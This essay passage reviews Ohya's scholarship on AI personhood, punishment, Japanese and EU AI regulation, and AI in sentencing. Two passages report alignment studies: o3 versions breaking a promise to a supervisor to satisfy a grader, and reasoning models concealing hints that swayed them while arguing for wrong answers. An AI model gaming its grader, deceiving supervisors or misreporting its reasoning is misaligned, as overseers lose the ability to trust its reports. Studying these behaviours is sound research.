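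In *AI and Law*, a short piece for Keio, Ohya asks whether there is any point in punishing a self-driving car that caused an accident after learning from wrong data. In 2024 he left the question open for AGI, saying only that society needs an answer before it recognises AGI as a holder of human rights.

In his 2016 handout, Ohya had gone a little further and wondered whether the law could deal with harm from AI through fines, as a way of sharing out the losses. He reasoned that penal theory has partly moved from retribution, which blames a person for a free choice, towards preventing further harm, and that courts convict companies even though companies feel nothing. An AI would need its own money to pay fines, which again suggests something like Pagallo's digital peculium. Engineers could also prevent further harm by retraining or deleting a dangerous system, whether or not it could suffer.

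He saw a political risk in this. In the handout, he borrows a Buddhist contrast between open and secret teaching. The open teaching is that people answer for what they freely chose, but in private lawyers increasingly treat responsibility as a way of deciding who bears a loss. Companies have not fully exposed this gap, because they act through people, and a manager can bow to the victims. When an AI causes the harm, there may be no such person. Ohya feared that people who saw how the system worked would trust it less, and he mentioned the possibility of a new Luddite movement. One of his best points about instrumental personhood is that a rule may distribute losses efficiently and still fail because victims want somebody to blame.

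### Whether human beings are separate

Ohya then argues against himself, saying that both difficulties arise because modern law starts from the separate, independent individual, and that several schools of thought deny human beings are like that.

Communitarians such as the American philosopher Michael Sandel hold that people are born into a culture that shapes who they are. Taken far enough, this view makes each person part of a network, but Ohya adds that most communitarians do not go that far, and that Sandel thinks people can criticise what they inherit. Ethicists of care, following Carol Gilligan, start from the fact that everyone needs looking after in infancy and usually in old age. They doubt lawyers' assumption that individuals are independent. Consumer lawyers used to treat children and the elderly as exceptions who needed protection, but some now argue that anybody can be led into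 a rash decision in the right online setting. On any of these views, the fault may lie in modern law, and AGI would be an occasion to rethink it.

These replies weaken the claim that people are independent, but they do not show that people are transparent to one another. A mother whose baby depends on her completely still has to guess why it is crying. People who share a culture also often vote against each other, so the voting problem remains. The argument from consumer law depends partly on Ohya's use of "vulnerability" as the English for two Japanese terms, one for the capacity to be wounded (可傷性) and one for weakness in the face of manipulation (脆弱性). An AGI might well have the weakness without the capacity to be wounded.

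Ohya's notes for a study group point to a better reply. In them, he describes the individual as something that legal institutions create (Ohya, 2021). When an employee injures a customer, for example, the employer has to pay and can recover only a limited amount from the employee. A chain of people and decisions led to the harm, and the law draws a line at a convenient point in it. If the law can draw such lines between people, it could presumably draw them inside a network of machines, or around a person and a machine together, as one model in his current grant project does. The number of votes would then be a political choice, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of essential personhood, because such a theory was meant to base personhood on what the being is.

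### Why an AI cannot be evil

In *AI, Evil, and Ethics*, published a year before the AGI paper, Ohya (2023) imagines a driver who hits three pedestrians rather than brake suddenly and injure himself. People would blame him and perhaps call him evil. If a self-driving car did the same to protect its passenger, people might call it badly made, but any moral complaint would concern the manufacturer. A volcano that kills people is not evil either. Ohya concludes that current AI cannot be evil because it has no mind, and that "this is precisely why it is a problem".

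His reason has to do with how people decide whether to trust a statement, which they often do by asking what the speaker stands to gain. A court will usually believe a defendant who confesses freely, because the confession hurts him, but it will check a denial more carefully. This method works only if the speaker has intentions and interests, and Ohya thinks a chatbot has neither. In his example, a chatbot answers a question about Ohya by describing an American professional wrestler of the 1980s. The chatbot gains nothing by the error, so readers cannot detect it by looking for a motive, and the confident tone is only their impression. Ohya can spot the mistake, but people mostly ask about things they do not already know.

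He therefore calls AI "althuman", a being of a different kind from humans rather than one above or below them on the same scale. Animals are closer to us. A dog that hides evidence of its misbehaviour seems to feel guilty, and its owner can recognise this. Ohya contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) warns that AI far more capable than humans could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In Ohya's view, Bostrom places AI beyond humans on a scale that starts with animals.

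The contrast is weaker than Ohya makes it. Bostrom ranks machines by what they can do, but he also warns readers against expecting them to have human motives. He argues that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, and that a very capable system with a badly chosen goal could be disastrous without malice or consciousness. A machine could therefore be both althuman in its motives and superhuman in its abilities. Ohya comes close to this view in 2024, when he discusses HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He suggests that removing the crew may have been the rational choice for a machine that did not share human ethics, rather than the malfunction that viewers often take it to be.

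The real disagreement is about whether AI systems pursue anything. There is now evidence on this from reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's answers and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of the same version on two different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

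A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so more training made the model follow its grader much more closely. The finding covers particular coding tasks and unreleased versions of one model, but it is strong evidence that what such a model has learned about its grader can influence what it does.

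None of this requires an AI to be conscious. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader, and a "belief" here need only be stored information that affects what the model does. Ohya's word "intent" can mean a conscious wish or a steady direction in behaviour, but his courtroom method needs only the second. If training rewarded a coding model for finished tasks, its admission of failure deserves more belief than its report that a task is finished, which deserves the suspicion a court gives to a denial.

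The method is harder to use on a model than on a defendant, though. Most users do not know what the grader rewarded, and there is still no obvious motive for the wrestler answer. Models can also recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues found cases in which a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, so an answer that seemed to go against the model's interest served that interest. Ohya allows for something similar in court, where a defendant may confess falsely to protect somebody else.

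The evidence does not show that AI systems are any closer to essential personhood, since a system can act on what it expects a grader to reward without being able to suffer. The evidence is more relevant to punishment. If a penalty changes what a system expects its grader to reward, it may change the system's behaviour without causing pain, so deterrence may depend less on vulnerability than Ohya supposes. But the penalty would work only while the system expected somebody to be grading it.

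## Government guidelines and decisions left to AI

While Ohya was writing about the machines of 2045, he also helped the Japanese government write rules for AI systems that companies already sell. He would let such systems make many routine decisions, but he thinks a court's judgment needs something they could not yet provide when he wrote about it in 2024.

### The committees and what they produced

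The first of the guidelines was the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which a Cabinet Office panel drafted in 2018. In 2022 Ohya listed himself as a member of that panel. In February 2019 the government created a successor council to turn the panel's work into a formal proposal, and a council of ministers adopted the principles on 29 March. Ohya was on the successor council in April 2023. For Keio University he summed up the values behind the principles as dignity, diversity and sustainability. The text applies these values to seven areas, including privacy, education and fair competition, and sets no penalties.

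The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has its own body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, and published guidelines for AI developers in 2017 and for AI users in 2019. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added guidelines on company governance, last updated in January 2022, according to a timeline by METI official Iino in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (2024). In 2023 the two ministries began merging the three sets of guidelines. Their overview, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), records a draft that December, a month of public comments from 20 January 2024, and publication of the AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.0, on 19 April.

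Each ministry consulted its own experts. Ohya was a member of the Conference on the day the guidelines were published, but he was not on METI's study group. His name is also absent from *第9回 AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 委員名簿* (2026), METI's list for the group's March 2026 meeting. His influence on the guidelines therefore came through the communications ministry, although membership lists don't show which passages he shaped.

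The guidelines address developers, providers and business users of AI separately. Under them, each group should match its precautions to the size and likelihood of the risk. Compliance is voluntary. According to a METI presentation from July 2025, officials revise the text about once or twice a year, with no fixed schedule.

In October 2024 Ohya was an ordinary member of the Conference's AI Governance study group. By November 2025 he was its deputy chair, under Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, and he still held that post on 7 August 2026. He left the Conference itself between March and September 2025. This looks like a reorganisation, because his co-editor Kozuka and several others also left the Conference while staying on the study group.

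### Why Japan preferred guidelines

Hard law is passed by a parliament and enforced by the state. Soft law consists of guidelines without legal penalties, so a company that ignores one risks little more than public disapproval. Ohya told Keio University in 2024 that most people in the Japanese debate seemed to favour soft law, mainly because the technology changes faster than statutes. He said that amending a Japanese statute can easily take ten years, so if parliament misjudges a technology, the country may have to live with a bad law for that long.

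He also thinks AI poses an unusual kind of risk. In his 2022 slides, he contrasted it with nuclear power, space flight and the life sciences, whose problems he calls "known unknowns". Scientists in those fields understand roughly what might go wrong, and a regulator's main difficulty is knowing as much as the industry it supervises. AI brings "unknown unknowns", because even a system's developers may not foresee how it will develop. Hiring experts cannot solve that problem, since the experts do not know either. Ohya concludes that people must work out the rules while the technology develops, with researchers, companies, consumers and lawyers all taking part.

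Japanese officials use what they call a multi-stakeholder process, in which they bring the parties together, listen to each, and settle on a text that nearly everyone can accept. Ohya admits that a critic could call the results half-hearted, though a supporter would call them balanced.

The process also takes time, which officials do not always allow. In June 2026 a business group, the Japan Association of New Economy, complained that it had less than a week to comment on a draft of the national AI plan, and that officials had handled an earlier set of AI guidelines in much the same way. No parliament votes on a guideline, so its authority depends heavily on proper consultation, and companies have less reason to obey it if the consultation was rushed.

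More seriously, Ohya himself doubts how far the large American technology firms, which critics accuse of doing as they please, will follow a Japanese guideline. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Facebook all have people on the study group where he is deputy chair, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not. Officials can use the meetings to persuade the firms that take part, and a firm that helped to write a text may find it awkward to reject it in public. But it can still quietly ignore the text once compliance becomes expensive.

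### Binding rules in Europe and credit scores in China

Ohya recalled that Japan, the United States and Europe agreed at the OECD around 2019 to start with guidelines. The European Union later decided that these were not enough. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as subliminal manipulation. Providers of high-risk systems must show that the systems meet set standards before selling them. Limited-risk systems carry lighter duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, and most other systems carry almost none.

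The best argument for the Act is that it deals with the weakness Ohya admits. A firm that wants European customers must comply wherever its headquarters are, and the fine for a banned practice can reach 7% of its worldwide turnover.

Speaking shortly before the Act passed, Ohya doubted that anyone could grade most risks in advance. Subliminal control is easy to classify, but he pointed to reports of a person who took their own life after a chatbot had led them towards it. Most people use chatbots harmlessly, so an assessor might well call one low-risk even though it could be dangerous for a user in a particular state of mind. Supporters of the Act can answer that the grades are not final, because the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list and providers of high-risk systems must keep monitoring them after sale. These corrections will often come after somebody has suffered harm,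 which is also when Japanese officials would revise a guideline. European regulators, however, can then order a firm to change its product.

Ohya also has doubts about the Act's ban on certain systems that score people. He suspects that its drafters had Chinese credit scores in mind, and he finds the spread of those scores understandable. In his account, the Chinese state had not made society safe enough for people to trust strangers, so they relied on relatives and old acquaintances. Public institutions had no such ties to the people they served, so libraries asked borrowers for a deposit in case they kept the books, and hospitals asked patients for one before treatment.

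The Chinese company Alibaba began giving its users scores from 350 to 950, which its group used to help set interest rates on loans. Users could show the score on their phones, and soon libraries, hospitals and businesses were waiving deposits for anyone above a certain number. Ohya understands that middle-class people can usually reach 600, and life became easier for them. Japanese hotels rarely ask for a deposit, so he sees no benefit in bringing the scores to Japan.

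This is a sweeping description of Chinese society, but it explains why people might welcome a score that outsiders see only as a tool of control. Ohya also partly agrees with the European view. He accepts that scores shut out people at the bottom, and that they become dangerous once public services depend on them. He described the ban as applying to scoring by public bodies. The final Act also covers private firms, but only if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the original data. For example, a library that turned away borrowers because of their shopping habits might break it.

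### The 2025 law

In the same interview, Ohya said he did not expect Japan to regulate AI by statute in the near future. However, after the EU adopted its data-protection regulation, Japan strengthened its own privacy law so that personal data could keep flowing from Europe, and he thought the EU's AI Act might put similar pressure on Japan to legislate.

Parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, little more than a year later, but it hardly contradicts him. The Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies set up an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister. It requires the government to adopt a basic plan, issue guidelines in line with international norms, and study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. The government may respond to such cases with guidance or advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate with these measures.

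The Act contains no fines, banned uses or risk grades, and companies don't need approval to release a model. Science Portal's *The AI Act [Part 1]* (2026) introduced an interview with Hirano, the study group's chair, by describing Japan as still having no law that comprehensively regulates AI.

Japanese officials have continued to favour promoting AI and issuing advice. The Cabinet Office's slides from July 2026 present AI largely as a remedy for labour shortages, low investment and stagnant wages. METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) interprets existing law to address who pays for damage involving AI. The 2025 Act mostly gives soft law a firmer legal basis by requiring the government to write guidelines that ministries used to write on their own initiative.

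### Recognising what AI has made

In his 2023 essay on AI and evil, Ohya argued that society should first make AI output recognisable. People cannot discuss its errors, or keep it out of places where it does not belong, unless they know which texts and pictures came from a machine. He thinks AI has no motives for readers to weigh, so they depend more on knowing a text's origin. He called for a legal and technical framework that would let people identify AI products, evaluate them and sometimes exclude them. It should also let them trace who had a system produce something, in what form, and from what training. The EU was then discussing compulsory labels, and its AI Act now requires providers to mark synthetic output in a form that machines can detect.

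Labels work best when users are honest, because anyone can paraphrase a marked text or run a downloaded model that adds no mark. Much writing is also part human and part AI. If a lawyer has a model draft a letter and then rewrites half of it, neither "human" nor "AI" describes the result. Ohya's idea of treating a person and their AI as one legal unit makes labelling even harder. Tracing works better than labelling for the letter, since a record of who used which system still identifies somebody who can answer for it.

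### X-rays, nursery places and prison sentences

Ohya thinks people now face too many decisions to make them all well, so they should leave the less important ones to AI and save their attention for the rest. For example, a doctor who looks at thousands of X-rays in a day will tire and start to miss things. If AI first removes the images that are clearly normal, the doctor can study the others properly.

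Whether this helps depends on the mistakes at both stages. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 images show a cancer, and that a tired doctor who reads them all misses five. If an AI system first removes 7,000 images, including one that shows a cancer, the doctor can read the other 3,000 more carefully and might miss only two. Two more patients then get a timely diagnosis, but no one has looked at the image the system wrongly removed. In *AI and Law*, Ohya describes a related case, in which an AI misses the shadow of a cancer and the doctor fails to notice. He thinks it unclear whether existing civil and criminal law can deal with it.

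He also takes part in the communications ministry's discussions about AI in public offices. He says some local governments hesitate even to use automatic transcription, while others adopt AI eagerly without noticing the problems. The National Tax Agency already uses AI to choose which tax returns to investigate. If the system took a taxpayer's occupation into account, that might be discrimination. Ohya wants officials to specify which tasks they may hand over to AI, to encourage hesitant offices to use it and restrain reckless ones.

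Ohya gives the allocation of nursery places as an example of a task suitable for AI. A council gives each family points, for instance for having a single parent or a parent in work, and families with more points have priority for the nursery they want. Staff used to spend days on the allocation, but a computer finishes it almost at once. Ohya approves because clear criteria settle the priorities beforehand and only a large calculation remains.

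The points contain most of the value judgments, but the software also needs a goal. Giving the family with the most points its first choice may split up two siblings from another family. Whoever tells the computer to maximise the satisfaction of all the families must decide how much each disappointment counts, and parents may never hear of that decision.

Ohya gives criminal sentencing as an example of a task where AI should only assist. Japanese courts reportedly already have a system that finds similar past cases and shows judges the usual range of sentences. Every case also has facts that no database contains, so Ohya wants a human judge to consider the system's result and make the final decision. He said the guidelines reflected this idea. This works only if judges are willing to depart from the usual range, and busy judges may find it easier to stay within it.

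### Reasons and causes

Ohya's objections to automated judgment go beyond missing facts. He wrote about the subject in "AI and Judiciary Decisions", a chapter in Régis, Denis and colleagues' *Human-Centered AI* (2024). In place of a summary, the chapter's entry in Keio's register contains the end of Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which two men kill K., who has never seen his judge. Ohya restates the chapter's main argument in his AGI paper and traces it to his 2006 book on legal interpretation.

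A cause explains how a decision came about, whereas a reason justifies it. Suppose a judge sends a burglar to prison for three years. The causes might include the judge's upbringing and a bad night's sleep. The reasons might be that the burglar planned the crime carefully and had committed others. The burglar could learn every cause of the decision and still not know whether he deserved three years.

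In Ohya's view, "explainable AI" often gives the cause of a decision when people want a justification. For example, a tool might show that earlier convictions did the most to raise the sentence a system recommended for a burglar, but the burglar could still ask why earlier convictions should count. Ohya wrote in 2024 that AI could not yet provide such a justification.

He adds that some judgments change the standard that people judge by. In 1896 the US Supreme Court accepted racial segregation as long as the separate facilities were equal. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it held that separating schoolchildren by race was itself a denial of equality. A more careful comparison of the separate schools could not have led to that result. In Japan, people understood equal voting rights to mean one vote each until 1976, when the Supreme Court considered how many voters each seat represented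 and found the distribution of seats unconstitutional. Ohya suggests that the creative work of changing standards may remain a human task for the time being.

The simplest version of his claim is less convincing now, because current models write fluent justifications for almost any decision. But those justifications may not match what produced the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If adding the hint made a model switch to that option, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded wrong answers if a hint pointed to them. It learned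 to follow the hints almost every time, rarely mentioned them, and sometimes wrote a long argument for the wrong answer.

Another Anthropic team, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. All these models are old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

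Under Ohya's distinction, the mismatch in the addition is harmless, because carrying the one is a good justification for 95 whatever happened inside the model. Human judges are in a similar position. Some American legal realists thought judges often reach a result by hunch and look for reasons afterwards, yet lawyers still assess a judgment by the reasons in it. A rule that disqualified AI for any such mismatch would also disqualify many judges.

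The hints are more troubling, because courts do care about some causes of a decision. If a judge takes a bribe and then writes a flawless judgment, a higher court will set it aside. A model that follows a hint and leaves it out of its reasoning is in a similar position. Such influences can easily affect sentencing, where there may be equally good reasons for three years and for four. A reader who checked only the reasons would find no fault with either sentence, even if a stray phrase in the prosecutor's file had decided between them. Judges would therefore still need the causal tools that Ohya finds inadequate, to check for improper influence.

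People affected by a decision also have an interest in knowing what caused it. Research in Japan on "AI judges", reported in an article published by the Japanese Psychological Association (日本心理学会, 2025), found that people's acceptance of an AI judge depended heavily on whether they could see how it decided, as well as on how well it performed. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, connect rights to an explanation with a person's ability to contest a decision. A defendant who does not know that his occupation affected his sentence cannot challenge it on that ground.

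Ohya could also reply that giving a reason means claiming that a decision is right, since he denies that AI has the intentions needed to claim anything. On this view, a model's text becomes a court's reasons only when a judge reads it, agrees with it and takes responsibility for it. The judge must therefore be able to tell a sound argument from one that merely reads well.

### How lawyers would learn

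Ohya worries that AI may take away the work through which lawyers acquire that ability. He writes in the AGI paper that much teaching relies on example and repetition. Children, for instance, learn difficult skipping-rope jumps by watching and trying. Few courses explicitly teach Japanese law students that "Article 9, paragraph 2" and "Article 9-2" are different provisions, or when to use each of two formal words for "and". Most students learn these things by imitating what they read.

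Training continues like this at work, where a new lawyer checks a short, simple contract, a senior colleague corrects the result, and the contracts gradually get harder. When Ohya wrote, software had already automated most of the paperwork for taxes and property registration, and companies were selling AI that reviewed simple contracts. He asks how beginners will learn to do the difficult work if AI does all the easy work.

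Ohya looks for an answer in painting. The artist Hideki Nakazawa argues that painters turned to other aims after photography ended the demand for faithful likenesses. Nakazawa says students of contemporary art study art history, but they learn to criticise and propose new standards without copying older techniques. Ohya concludes that lawyers may need explicit methods of this kind for learning to question and revise legal values.

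The comparison is imperfect, because an art critic doesn't need to know how to paint, but a lawyer who wants to change contract law still has to know what a clause does. Teachers could keep setting simple contracts as exercises, much as schools still teach arithmetic to children who own calculators. Law firms have a harder problem, because beginners used to learn by doing work that clients paid for, and clients have little reason to pay for it when software does it cheaply.

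Ohya set this problem in the AGI society of 2045, a date he suggested in 2024. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. His worry about training does not depend on AGI, since AI could already review simple contracts when he wrote.
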